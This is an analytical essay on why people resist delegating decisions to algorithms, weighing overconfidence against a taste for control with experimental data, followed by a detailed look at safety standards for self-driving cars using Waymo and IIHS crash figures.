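To measure c, the three economists asked 610 students in Amsterdam and Munich to estimate their chance of finishing in the top half on a logic quiz. For some students, the alternative to betting on the quiz was the usual lottery. For the others, it was a bet on how well they had reproduced strings of numbers in an earlier task, with a prize ticket that made the overall odds the same. These students would be betting on themselves whatever estimate they gave, so a taste for control gave them no reason to exaggerate.

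Students with the usual lottery gave themselves a 64.2% chance on average, and the others 54.5%. The rational average is 50%, so 9.7 of the 14.2 points of apparent overconfidence, or 68%, disappeared when exaggerating no longer gave students extra control. The implied value of c is about 0.18. The students had already finished the number task, so betting on it may have felt less like being in control than betting on the coming quiz. If so, the true value of c is higher.

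The preference for control weakens some of the evidence for overplacement but doesn't remove it. If Benoît, Dubra and Moore's students inflated their answers by the same 18%, the average chance they actually believed they had was about 57% rather than 67%. Those who had got three or four practice questions right would have believed they had about a 60% chance of finishing in the top half, but only around 40% of them did.

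The same problem affects the estimate of the control premium. A participant in Owens and colleagues' experiment might privately give herself a 50% chance and her partner 55%. With c at 0.18, she would report 59% for herself and 55% for him, and then bet on herself. The researchers would think she was following her beliefs, when in fact she had given up 5 percentage points to keep control. The 8% to 15% estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. When Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli repeated Owens and colleagues' belief questions with both payment rules, the usual rule raised people's stated chances by 3 points, which matters because the whole premium was only 3 to 6 points.

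A second experiment, with 196 students, suggests that people specifically enjoy winning by doing well. Some students could bet on finishing in the bottom half. Their answers implied a 68% chance of finishing in the top half, about the same as the 66% from students who bet on doing well. If people liked any bet that depended on themselves, the first group should have exaggerated their chance of doing badly. The similar percentages alone are also consistent with people having no preference for control, so the interpretation depends on the first experiment.

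If that interpretation is right, H and k in the threshold model are not independent. A clerk who expects to judge most claims correctly also expects to enjoy more successes of her own, so overestimating herself would raise both her standard for the program and the value she places on keeping the decision. The economists found only mixed evidence in their data that the premium grows with confidence. But they cite 1991 work by Heath and Tversky in which people preferred betting on their own answers to betting on an equally likely lottery only in subjects they felt competent in. Professionals may therefore value control more than other people do.

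### Algorithms that people can adjust

If people want control for its own sake, a little might satisfy them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants earned more for accurate predictions, and could use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model. The researchers told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. This warning matters because people often abandon an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes.

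Some participants had to take the model's forecasts as they were. Others could adjust every forecast by a limited amount, or change 10 of the 20 as much as they liked. An earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues includes another study, in which people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. These are the shares of people who chose the model:

| Study | No changes allowed | Limited adjustment of every forecast | Any change to half the forecasts |
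|---|---|---|---|
| Students' maths ranks, laboratory (288 people) | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| Students' maths ranks, online (816 people) | 47% | 71% (up to 10), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) | not tested |
| States' airline passengers, online (1,040 people) | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |

Cutting the permitted adjustment from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to how many people used the model. On average, people who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by only 5, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by only 1.3. Dietvorst and colleagues didn't test an allowance smaller than 2, so nobody knows whether half a percentile would work as well.

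They didn't ask for participants' beliefs before the choice, as Owens and colleagues had, so overconfidence could still explain some of this. A participant might have accepted the model because she expected to correct its mistakes. But adjustments of up to 2 percentiles can reduce an average error of 17.5 to 15.5 at best, so someone who thought her own forecasts were off by only 12 should still have refused the model. Being able to adjust the forecasts should have changed the decisions of only those people who believed their own error was between 15.5 and 17.5, and it seems unlikely that the extra fifth of participants who accepted the model all fell in that range. A wish to have some say in the result is a better explanation. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* calls this a preference for authorship and applies it both to choices about these algorithms and to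 experiments in which people refused to delegate to other people.

However, the desire for control may not fully explain people's reluctance to delegate. *Self-choice preference* (2021) describes this reluctance as holding "irrespective of sense of control", so some people may just prefer to choose.

### What adjustment does to accuracy

In both studies of students' maths ranks, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors as a group than people who couldn't, because more of them used the model, which forecast better than they did.

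Getting more people to use the model doesn't always make their forecasts more accurate. In the airline study, people who could change half the forecasts by any amount chose the model much more often than people who could change nothing, but their forecasts were no more accurate. They moved the model's ranks by about 4 places on average on the ten forecasts they were free to change, compared with fewer than 2 for people who could move each rank by at most 5 places. A limit on the size of each change seems safer than a limit on the number of changes.

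Dietvorst and colleagues ran a further experiment with 818 people that shows what the adjustments cost. In the first round, participants had no choice of method. Those who had to use the model unchanged made significantly smaller errors than those who could change it freely, and about the same errors as those who could change it by up to 10 percentiles. In the second round, people chose a method for themselves, with these average errors in percentiles:

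| Method chosen | Average error |
|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts alone | 24.5 |

Careful people may have been more likely to choose the better methods, so the methods may not explain all of the differences. But the order is the same as in the first round. Adjustment tends to be harmful unless it is tightly limited, though even unlimited adjustment beats ignoring the model.

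Among people who could adjust the model in the first round, some 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it unchanged in the first. The people who were forced to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had less chance to discover how bad they were at forecasting. That could explain the difference, even if having a little control does not build trust.

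The insurance clerk's threshold of 87 included 4 points for control. If letting her make small changes to the program's judgements removes those points, her threshold falls to 83, and she still refuses the program, which scores 76. Showing her that she really scores 70 wasn't enough either, because it only lowered her threshold to 77. If her employer does both, her threshold falls to 73 and she accepts the program. Her changes might make the program wrong on one or two more claims per hundred, but the office would still get several more right than before.

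All of these models predicted a single number, so a small adjustment is easy to define. It is harder to define for an AI agent that negotiates a contract, where changing one sentence can undo everything else. Letting people approve the final offer might give them the same feeling of control, but it would also let them reject a good deal.

### Is the premium larger towards machines?

People also pay to keep control of decisions that would otherwise go to another person. Owens and colleagues found this premium in an experiment that involved no machines, so a person who refuses to hand a decision to an AI may be just as reluctant to hand it to a colleague.

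Dietvorst and colleagues studied about 2,000 participants, offering some a statistical model's forecasts and others an earlier participant's. Both groups were told that the forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised use of the person's forecasts from 21% to 41% and use of the model's from 46% to 69%. The odds of using the forecasts rose by a factor of 2.6 in both cases.

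People valued the chance to adjust a machine's forecasts about as much as a person's. They were also more willing to accept the machine than the person in the first place. Both results are evidence against a special reluctance to give up control to machines, at least for a task like this one. But the person was an earlier participant, not an expert, and people might have been more willing to leave a doctor's or a teacher's forecast unchanged. The experiment also measured how many people accepted, rather than what they would pay, so it can't show whether k is exactly the same for both.

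This supports treating k in the threshold model as a general price of delegation, and counting any special distrust of machines in m.

### When wanting control is reasonable

People keep some decisions for instrumental reasons, and a researcher who counts those reasons as part of a taste for control will overestimate that taste. The partner in the quiz experiment had no reason to act against the participant's interests, but a company that sells an AI system may have one. A customer who keeps the final say over an AI shopping assistant might be protecting herself against recommendations that suit the seller, rather than keeping a choice she enjoys making.

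Another good reason is knowing something the algorithm doesn't. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments can improve a forecast when the forecaster has important information the model lacks. A teacher who knows that a student was ill on the day of the test should change the prediction by more than 2 percentiles. In their experiments, participants mostly had the same facts as the model, so the results provide little evidence about how tightly to restrict people who know more.

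The rest is a preference for control itself, which Owens and colleagues are careful not to call a mistake. Someone who loses money because she overrates herself is worse off by her own standards, but if she loses it because she likes to rely on herself, it isn't clear that she is worse off overall, since people pay for many other things they enjoy.

This defence is strongest when the person who enjoys the control also bears the losses. Participants in the quiz experiment gave up their own winnings. When the insurance clerk keeps control, the claimants bear the losses from her mistakes, and her pleasure in deciding is a poor reason for them to accept more errors. A patient has a much stronger case for choosing her own treatment than her doctor has for making that choice.

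The defence also assumes that people know how much they give up by keeping control. In the quiz experiment, those who saw both chances on the screen bet on themselves somewhat less often than those who didn't, and hardly anyone bet on themselves when their own chance was more than 20 points lower. If people treat AI systems the same way, the preference for control will affect decisions mainly when the human and the system are nearly equal, and less as the system's advantage grows. But people would have to believe that the system is better, and someone who overrates herself may go on thinking she is nearly its equal long after that has stopped being true.

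## Self-driving cars and the choice of a human driver to compare them with

Companies and officials often promise that self-driving cars will be safer than a human driver. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, pointed out that this can only mean safer than the average driver, because the figures describe whole populations. Most drivers think they are safer than average, so a car that meets this standard may still seem less safe to them than their own driving. Nees asked American drivers online how safely they drove, and how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one, or allow such cars on public roads. In each case, most wanted the car to be safer than they thought they were.

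Their answer about public roads is the hardest to defend. A very good driver has a good reason not to buy a car that drives worse than she does. But her roads get safer when her neighbours switch to cars that drive better than they do, even if those cars drive worse than she does. Keeping the cars off the road until they outperform her would leave her neighbours driving for longer. In the threshold model, H should be the neighbours' performance here, so these drivers were either using the wrong H or asking for a large margin, m.

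### Three studies of what people ask of a self-driving car

Shariff and colleagues tested the same idea in three studies and added a human driver for comparison. In the first, 1,745 Americans estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them, and the median answer was 66%. They also gave the lowest safety level at which they would accept a ride from a ride-sharing company, on a scale from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Half answered about a self-driving car, and half about a human driver whose safety record they could look up. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

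People who thought they were safer drivers wanted safer self-driving cars. Bonnefon reports in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that people who thought they were only 10% safer than average would settle for a car that was 10% safer, while those who thought they were 70% to 95% safer wanted a car that eliminated around 90% of accidents. Among people asked about a car 50% safer than average, the odds of accepting it were less than a quarter as high for those who thought they already drove more safely than that as for the rest.

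Taking the 66% literally would be a mistake. The scale started at the average, so participants could not rate themselves as worse than average, and someone who left the slider in the middle without thinking was counted as claiming to cause half as many accidents as other people. Shariff and colleagues suspect that many participants ignored the awkward wording and gave something like a percentile. Even taken literally, 66% could be roughly right for most drivers. Suppose a tenth of drivers cause two thirds of all accidents and the rest are equally safe as one another. If everyone drove like the safer nine tenths, accidents would fall by 63%.

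The second study, with 896 people, therefore asked for percentiles. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. Under Benoît, Dubra and Moore's rule, at most half of people can have an even or better chance of being in the top quarter, so this group was at the limit. Bonnefon reports that 5% of participants went well past any limit by giving themselves 100 out of 100, the score for the best driver in the country.

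This study's question mixed two scales. It described safety as a reduction in one's lifetime risk of dying in a crash, but participants had to answer with a percentile of drivers. A participant who answered 90 might have wanted a car that prevents 90% of deaths or a car that drives better than 90% of people, and these could be very different cars. The top of the scale was also labelled "Only if it were 100% safe", which is stricter than beating every human driver.

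In the second study's regressions, people who rated themselves above a given level (the 50th, 75th or 90th percentile) had between a seventh and a fifth of the same odds as other people of accepting a human driver at that level. For a self-driving car, they had a little over half the odds. People's opinion of their own driving therefore predicted what they would require of another person much better than what they would require of a car.

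### What happened when people learned about the bias

These findings are correlational, but the third study was an experiment. Shariff and colleagues recruited 1,925 people online and told half of them about the better-than-average effect, using driving as one of the examples. The lesson lowered people's ratings of their own driving from the 72.5th percentile to the 60.6th. It also lowered the level of safety they required from a human driver, but had no detectable effect on the level they required from a self-driving car.

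If people based their standard for self-driving cars on their own driving, lowering their opinion of themselves by 12 percentile points should have lowered that standard too. Judging from the test statistics, the lesson changed the threshold for human drivers by almost half a standard deviation and the threshold for self-driving cars by less than a tenth of one. The smaller change could easily be due to chance, though a small real effect is still possible. But the difference between the two results was itself statistically significant (p = 0.002), so the experiment wasn't simply too weak to detect anything.

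There may be another reason why people who rate their own driving highly want self-driving cars to be very safe. Cautious people probably drive more carefully than others and also expect more safety from any car they ride in. Some people may also choose high values on every survey slider. Either tendency would produce the correlation, and correcting people's view of their own driving would then not make them more willing to ride.

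The causal claim could still be true. Participants who had just read that everybody overrates themselves may have given a modest answer without believing it, although it would then be a little odd that they also relaxed their demands on human drivers. The timing may also have affected the result, because the study ran in May 2018, after fatal crashes involving Uber's and Tesla's automated driving. Shariff and colleagues cite American Automobile Association polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Frightened people may want a nearly perfect car whatever they think of their own driving, and calmer people might have responded to the lesson. Still, the researchers concluded that making people doubt their own driving may not be an effective way to make the cars more attractive.

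The experiment gives better evidence of a margin for machines. On average, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. They would have been passengers in both cases, so this gap of 11 percentile points is close to a direct measurement of m, at least for people imagining a ride in 2018.

All three studies asked about hypothetical rides, and Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when they can actually take one. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, provided 10,000 driverless taxi rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. These figures show that demand exists, but they don't include the people who refuse to ride or show what riders think of their own driving.

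Taxi rides are also a poor test of self-enhancement. Someone who hails a driverless taxi might otherwise have hailed one with a driver, so she is often comparing it with a stranger's driving rather than her own. A better test would be to follow owners of self-driving cars and see whether those who rate their own driving highly are slower to let the car drive.

### The average driver, measured twice

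A regulator can't set a separate standard for each passenger based on how well she thinks she drives. The simplest alternative is to compare self-driving cars with everyone who drives in the same area, as Waymo does in its latest analysis. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

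Waymo did this analysis itself, using crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, and it publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation. It doesn't give a separate result for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough. In a study of some of the same cities, human drivers were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over 271 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison.

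That study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), is by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Companies have had to report even trivial bumps, while ordinary drivers often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the companies' accounts of each incident and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%. The result is independent of Waymo, except that Waymo supplied the mileage, which no other company publishes, and wrote the accounts of its own crashes.

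Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. One reason for the reduction is that 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. This can't be the whole explanation, because airbags also go off in empty cars and Waymo found the same reduction in crashes that set off an airbag.

The agreement hides a large difference over what human drivers are like. Here are the injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco:

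| Analysis | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2022–2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% fewer |

The human baseline is five times as high in the first row as in the second. Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that it assumes go unreported, but that adjustment would only raise 1.27 to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, and dense areas have more crashes. Waymo's choice makes sense, because its cars should be compared with humans driving on the same streets. But the crash rate of "the average driver in San Francisco" depends heavily on how the average is calculated.

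Teoh and colleagues counted all police-reportable crashes, with or without injuries, and found that Waymo's advantage over human drivers was only 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police may explain the difference.

### A driver who always pays attention

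Teoh and colleagues write that comparing self-driving cars with the average driver measures them against how humans actually drive rather than how well a human could drive. They consider both comparisons legitimate and warn that crashing less often than humans doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

Waymo has also built a model of how well a human could drive. It is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", and represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested it on fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona:

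1. They reconstructed each crash on a computer and put Waymo's software in place of a driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake.
2. They picked out the cases where the software still needed an emergency manoeuvre. There were 16.
3. They ran those cases again with the NIEON driver taking over when the emergency began, at the speed and position the software had chosen.
4. They compared how many collisions each avoided and how badly people were likely to be hurt in the rest.

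Waymo's software avoided 12 of the 16 collisions, and the NIEON driver model avoided 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and the model reduced it by 84%. A difference of two collisions is small, but the software also had the lower injury risk in all 16 cases.

Every human driver sometimes looks away from the road, but the model never does. It also has an advantage no human could have. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that it tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and then keeps whichever turned out best, whereas a real driver has to choose before knowing the outcome.

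The comparison also favors Waymo because it covers only the last few seconds. A careful person might have slowed down earlier and avoided the emergency, but the NIEON driver always enters it at the same speed as Waymo's software. This could help or hurt the NIEON driver, depending on how well the software drives beforehand.

Waymo requires its software to pass a comparison with the NIEON model before it starts driverless service in a new area. For San Francisco and central Phoenix, Kusano and colleagues report more than 13,000 simulated scenarios, sorted into 35 groups by the type of conflict and who else was involved. To pass, the software had to do about as well as the model, or better, in each group but not in each scenario, and it passed. When the researchers then checked 419 simulated collisions from road testing, they found that a quarter involved situations the scenarios hadn't covered,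 so they added more. Because Waymo designed the test, built the human model and scored the results, they are weaker evidence than crash counts that outsiders can check, though they aren't necessarily wrong.

Nobody can compare Waymo's crash rate on real roads with the NIEON driver's. As Waymo explains, calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven, and there is no record of how many miles people drive while sober and fully attentive.

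### Careful and competent drivers in British and UN rules

The "careful and competent" standard in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes from ordinary traffic law. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, people commit an offence if their driving falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver. Parliament therefore holds automated vehicles to the standard it already sets for licensed drivers. The 2024 Act also aims for the vehicles to make British roads safer overall.

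The standard of a careful driver is easier to apply in a courtroom than in a test centre. A court can look at one incident and decide whether a careful driver would have done the same. An engineer who needs a number has to model that driver, as the UN did in Regulation 157, its rule for automated lane-keeping on highways. The regulation prohibits collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes a way to calculate which ones those are. Whether a collision counts as preventable depends on what the modelled driver could have done.

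Scanlon and colleagues object that the regulation's model driver takes a fixed time to respond, whereas real response times depend on the situation. People react quickly when a car ahead suddenly looms up and more slowly when the danger develops gradually, and it is often unclear when to start measuring the response. At 60 km/h, a car travels about four metres in a quarter of a second, so a small change in the assumed response time can change whether a collision counts as preventable.

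The two approaches have much in common, except that NIEON's response time varies with the situation. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a "careful" driver model as one that perceives risk in time and finds NIEON's braking similar to that of a Japanese model of this kind.

A self-driving fleet can pass on its crash rate but fail when compared with a model driver. For example, a fleet might have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but one of its cars might hit a child whom any attentive driver would have seen and avoided. Kusano and colleagues see a use for both methods, because the overall rate measures total risk, while the model driver helps to catch bad behaviour in particular situations that a good average could conceal.

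### How Waymo does against each driver

Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that covers 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment. Teoh and colleagues also judged who was mainly responsible for each of the 64 crashes they studied. They blamed Waymo's car in five and thought it might be to blame in another five.

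| Human comparator | How Waymo's cars compare |
|---|---|
| All drivers in the area, by Waymo's count | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| All drivers in the area, by Teoh and colleagues' count | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Drivers of newer cars | 90% fewer injury claims |
| The median American's opinion of her own driving (66% fewer accidents than average) | Slightly to clearly better |
| NIEON | Avoided 12 of 16 simulated collisions, against 10 |
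| A careful and competent driver | No measured rate |
| A driver who never causes a crash | Worse, with 5 to 10 such crashes in 50 million miles |

The fourth row is a rough comparison, because participants were thinking of accidents in general and of drivers across the whole country. But it suggests that self-enhancement matters less now than when Shariff and colleagues ran their surveys. A car 10% safer than average seemed less safe than almost everyone believed themselves to be. Waymo's cars now match or exceed the median self-rating, although drivers who believe that driving like theirs would eliminate 90% of accidents can still consider themselves safer.

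To beat Waymo's cars, a careful and competent driver would need to have less than 18% of the average driver's injury crashes by Waymo's count, or less than 32% of the average driver's police-reportable crashes by Teoh and colleagues' count. Both seem like a lot to expect from care alone, since other people still hit careful drivers. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 28 happened while its car was standing still. In San Francisco, though, the driver would need to have less than 65% of the average driver's police-reportable crashes, and leaving drunk, distracted and reckless drivers out of the average might well lower it that far. So Waymo probably meets the British standard in Phoenix, but on these figures it is hard to say whether it does in San Francisco.

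### Vanity or a reasonable standard

People who want self-driving cars to be safer than the average driver may want this because they overrate their own driving, and the same may be true of lawmakers. But none of these studies tested lawmakers, and there are good reasons for such a standard that have nothing to do with self-image.

The main objection to using the average driver as the baseline is that the average includes conduct the law forbids. If drunk drivers cause many of the crashes, a self-driving car could crash more often than a sober person and still beat the average. It would be strange to allow a manufacturer's cars more mistakes because drunk drivers crash so often. Kusano and colleagues make a similar point in defending NIEON, which they say represents reasonable behaviour behind the wheel, meaning attentive and unimpaired driving. A rule can reasonably require something that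 nobody manages all the time, as when everyone agrees that drivers should watch the road even though all drivers sometimes look at the radio.

Individual passengers can use the same reasoning. A woman who never drinks and drives can think she is safer than an average that includes people who do, without having an inflated view of her skill. She knows that she doesn't drive drunk far more reliably than she knows how good her reflexes are. But she can't easily know how much safer this makes her, so a claim like "I would eliminate two thirds of all accidents" is a guess, which self-enhancement can inflate.

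The third study also counts against vanity as the main explanation, since humbler drivers asked for cars that were just as safe. The standards may still be too high for other reasons, such as fear or a dislike of machines. But the fact that most people overrate their driving isn't enough to show that the public asks too much of self-driving cars. Showing that requires weighing the benefits and drawbacks of the standards.

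### What waiting costs, and what haste can cost

The best-known estimate of the harm from waiting comes from a 2017 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Groves. As Shariff and colleagues describe it, the report compared three policies, which would allow self-driving cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Over 30 years, the 10% policy would save hundreds of thousands more lives than waiting for near-perfect cars, because the cars would start saving lives sooner and would improve faster with experience on real roads.

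The estimate depends on people using the cars. If only 11% of people will ride in a car that is 10% safer than average, allowing it early would save far fewer lives than if everyone switched. So the public's standards can lead to more deaths even where the regulator's standard is low.

Waymo's cars have passed the 10% threshold by a wide margin, so the debate about them is now over higher thresholds, where the result depends on which figures are used. A regulator who required 75% would approve Waymo based on the company's own count of injury crashes, but refuse it based on Teoh and colleagues' count of police-reportable crashes. A regulator who required 90% would refuse it based on injury crashes, but approve it based on serious injuries. It is still unclear whether other companies' cars have passed 10%, because outsiders can't calculate their crash rates without their mileage.

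Bonnefon favours allowing self-driving cars once they have fewer accidents per mile than human drivers, but he notes that total deaths could still rise, because people might travel more if they didn't have to drive. In his example, human drivers kill seven people over a billion miles, while self-driving cars would kill five over the same distance. If the cars are so pleasant that everyone travels twice as far, ten people die instead of seven. This danger shrinks as the cars get safer. With a 30% safety advantage, a rise in mileage of a little over 40% would cancel the benefit, but with an 82% advantage people would have to travel more than five times as far.

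Bonnefon's other complication is that the victims may be different people. Some of the five might have survived if they had been driving themselves, and it isn't obvious that sacrificing them to save seven others is acceptable. He thinks it is, on balance. A stricter standard makes such victims rarer but doesn't remove the problem.

Self-driving cars can also have fewer crashes overall but more with one group of road users. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 19% more crashes with cyclists per mile than human drivers. That estimate was based on only three crashes, and the true figure could be anything from 62% fewer to more than three times as many. Waymo's longer record shows 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists, so there is little reason for alarm now. But in 2024, a regulator concerned about cyclists would have had good reason to ask for more evidence, even if the overall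 crash rate was impressive.

A 10% standard is also hard to apply because testing it takes so much driving. Telling a car that is 10% safer than human drivers from one that is equally safe takes enough miles for human drivers to have had nearly 400 crashes, since chance alone moves a count of 400 up or down by about 40, or 10%. At Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, that is about 100 million miles. For fatal crashes, at 22 per billion miles, it is about 17 billion. A large fleet can drive 100 million miles, but no company could drive 17 billion before launching its service. Regulators therefore have to ask for a bigger margin at the start or accept that they don't yet know whether the cars are safer.

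A serious failure can also set back the companies that were doing well. Teoh and colleagues recall that two crashes damaged public confidence and shut down programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. If early crashes frighten people away from cars that would have protected them, some of the lives that RAND expected an early start to save would be lost, though nobody has a good estimate of how many.

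Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state highway safety offices, takes the opposite view. In a statement reprinted in the Colorado Department of Transportation's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people have expected self-driving cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He has a point about the deaths, but people could remedy the double standard either by asking less of the cars or, as the Streetsblog headline about a "way too low" bar implies, by asking more of human drivers.

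Regulators can let a company with a modest but plausible safety advantage over human drivers run a small fleet, then require a wider and better-documented advantage before the fleet grows. Kusano and colleagues describe Waymo expanding in roughly this way, from a small area and limited conditions to harder ones as evidence accumulates. A small fleet gathers some of the experience that RAND counted on and puts fewer people at risk if the cars are worse than expected, though it also saves fewer lives than a large fleet if they are better.

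## Choosing between one's own judgement and an AI's

Surveys about self-driving cars can't easily show whether people reject a machine because they overrate themselves or because they distrust machines. An experiment can better separate these explanations by varying the alternative to the machine. Some participants choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, while others choose between the same algorithm's estimate and a stranger's. People who distrust machines should avoid the algorithm in both cases, but people who merely overrate themselves should avoid it only when the alternative is their own estimate.

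In terms of the threshold model, a person choosing between an algorithm and a stranger gives up the decision either way, so k drops out and her threshold is H(stranger) + m. If she is choosing between the algorithm and herself, it is H(self) + m + k. Subtracting one from the other removes the margin for machines and leaves

H(self) − H(stranger) + k

so the comparison separates distrust of machines from everything to do with oneself, but it doesn't separate a high opinion of oneself from a taste for control.

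### The same algorithm against oneself and against a stranger

Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran this comparison with 403 people, who were going to estimate how an American state ranked for airline passengers and could earn up to a dollar for accuracy. Before seeing any facts about the state, they chose whose estimate would determine their pay. They also rated their confidence in each:

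| Alternative to the algorithm | Chose the algorithm | Confidence in the algorithm | Confidence in the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 88% | 3.80 | 2.53 |
| Oneself | 66% | 3.72 | 2.86 |

Most people chose the algorithm whether the alternative was a stranger's estimate or their own, so there is no sign here of a general distrust of machines. But the share who chose it was 22 percentage points lower when the alternative was their own estimate. Confidence in the algorithm hardly differed between the two groups, whereas people had more confidence in their own estimates than in a stranger's.

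Logg and colleagues attribute the 22-point drop to overconfidence. That is probably part of the explanation, but the experiment didn't measure the control premium, which may also account for some of the drop.

The preference for algorithms also appears when people only receive advice. Researchers measure how much weight someone gives to advice by asking for an estimate, showing her the advice and letting her revise. If she guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, hears 163 and moves to 153, she has given the advice a weight of 50%. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and all received the same, nearly perfect advice. They gave it a weight of 45% if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The results were similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (37% and 21%) and even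 whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% and 26%). The 119 researchers who tried to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected people to prefer the human advice.

People can prefer an algorithm to other people and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, 671 people received either one random person's guess or an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people's guesses. Logg and colleagues calculate that participants would have been most accurate if they had given the single guess a weight of 50% and the algorithm's estimate 100%. Instead, they gave them 24% and 34%. They were right to think that the algorithm was better than a stranger, but they underestimated how much better it was than their own first guess.

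### Experts who ignore everyone

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 ordinary participants with 70 U.S. national security professionals. Everyone guessed a weight and estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, and that Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by a certain date. The ordinary participants relied more on an algorithm's advice than on people's, while the professionals relied little on either.

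The professionals ignored advice from people as well as from algorithms, which looks more like a high opinion of their own judgement than a distrust of machines. This seems to have hurt their accuracy. They were less accurate than the ordinary participants when the advice came from an algorithm, and about equally accurate when it came from people.

The finding about accuracy rests on only three forecasts, however, and the advice on one of them was bad. It put the chance of sanctions at 12%, but sanctions came two days before the deadline. A different choice of events could easily have made the professionals look right to resist the advice. These participants were also volunteers competing for raffle tickets, with less at stake than professionals who override AI at work.

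### After an algorithm makes a mistake

People sometimes stop liking algorithms after seeing one at work. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants play a university admissions officer and predict how well business students had done. A statistical model also predicted the students' performance. Participants chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's. Before choosing, some made practice forecasts for 15 students and learned the true results, some saw the model's forecasts and the true results, some did both and some did neither.

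In all four studies that compared people who had watched the model make forecasts with people who had not, those who had watched it were less likely to choose it. Yet across five studies, 83% of the 741 people who saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones saw the model do better. In the two studies where people forecast airline passenger numbers instead of student performance, their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

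Self-enhancement can't be the main explanation, because people also lost confidence in the model when the alternative was another participant, and often chose that stranger even though the stranger performed worse than the model. Dietvorst and colleagues found that lower confidence in the model helped explain the change in people's choices, while confidence in the human didn't.

There are signs that people were especially lenient with themselves. These are average ratings of confidence from 1 to 5:

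| Confidence in | Before seeing any forecasts | After seeing its, or the person's, forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The model, against oneself | 3.04 | 2.49 |
| Oneself | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| The model, against a stranger | 3.30 | 2.86 |
| The stranger | 3.11 | 2.79 |

Confidence in the model fell more than twice as much as confidence in oneself, but only about a third more than confidence in a stranger. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison is between separate studies and the differences are small.

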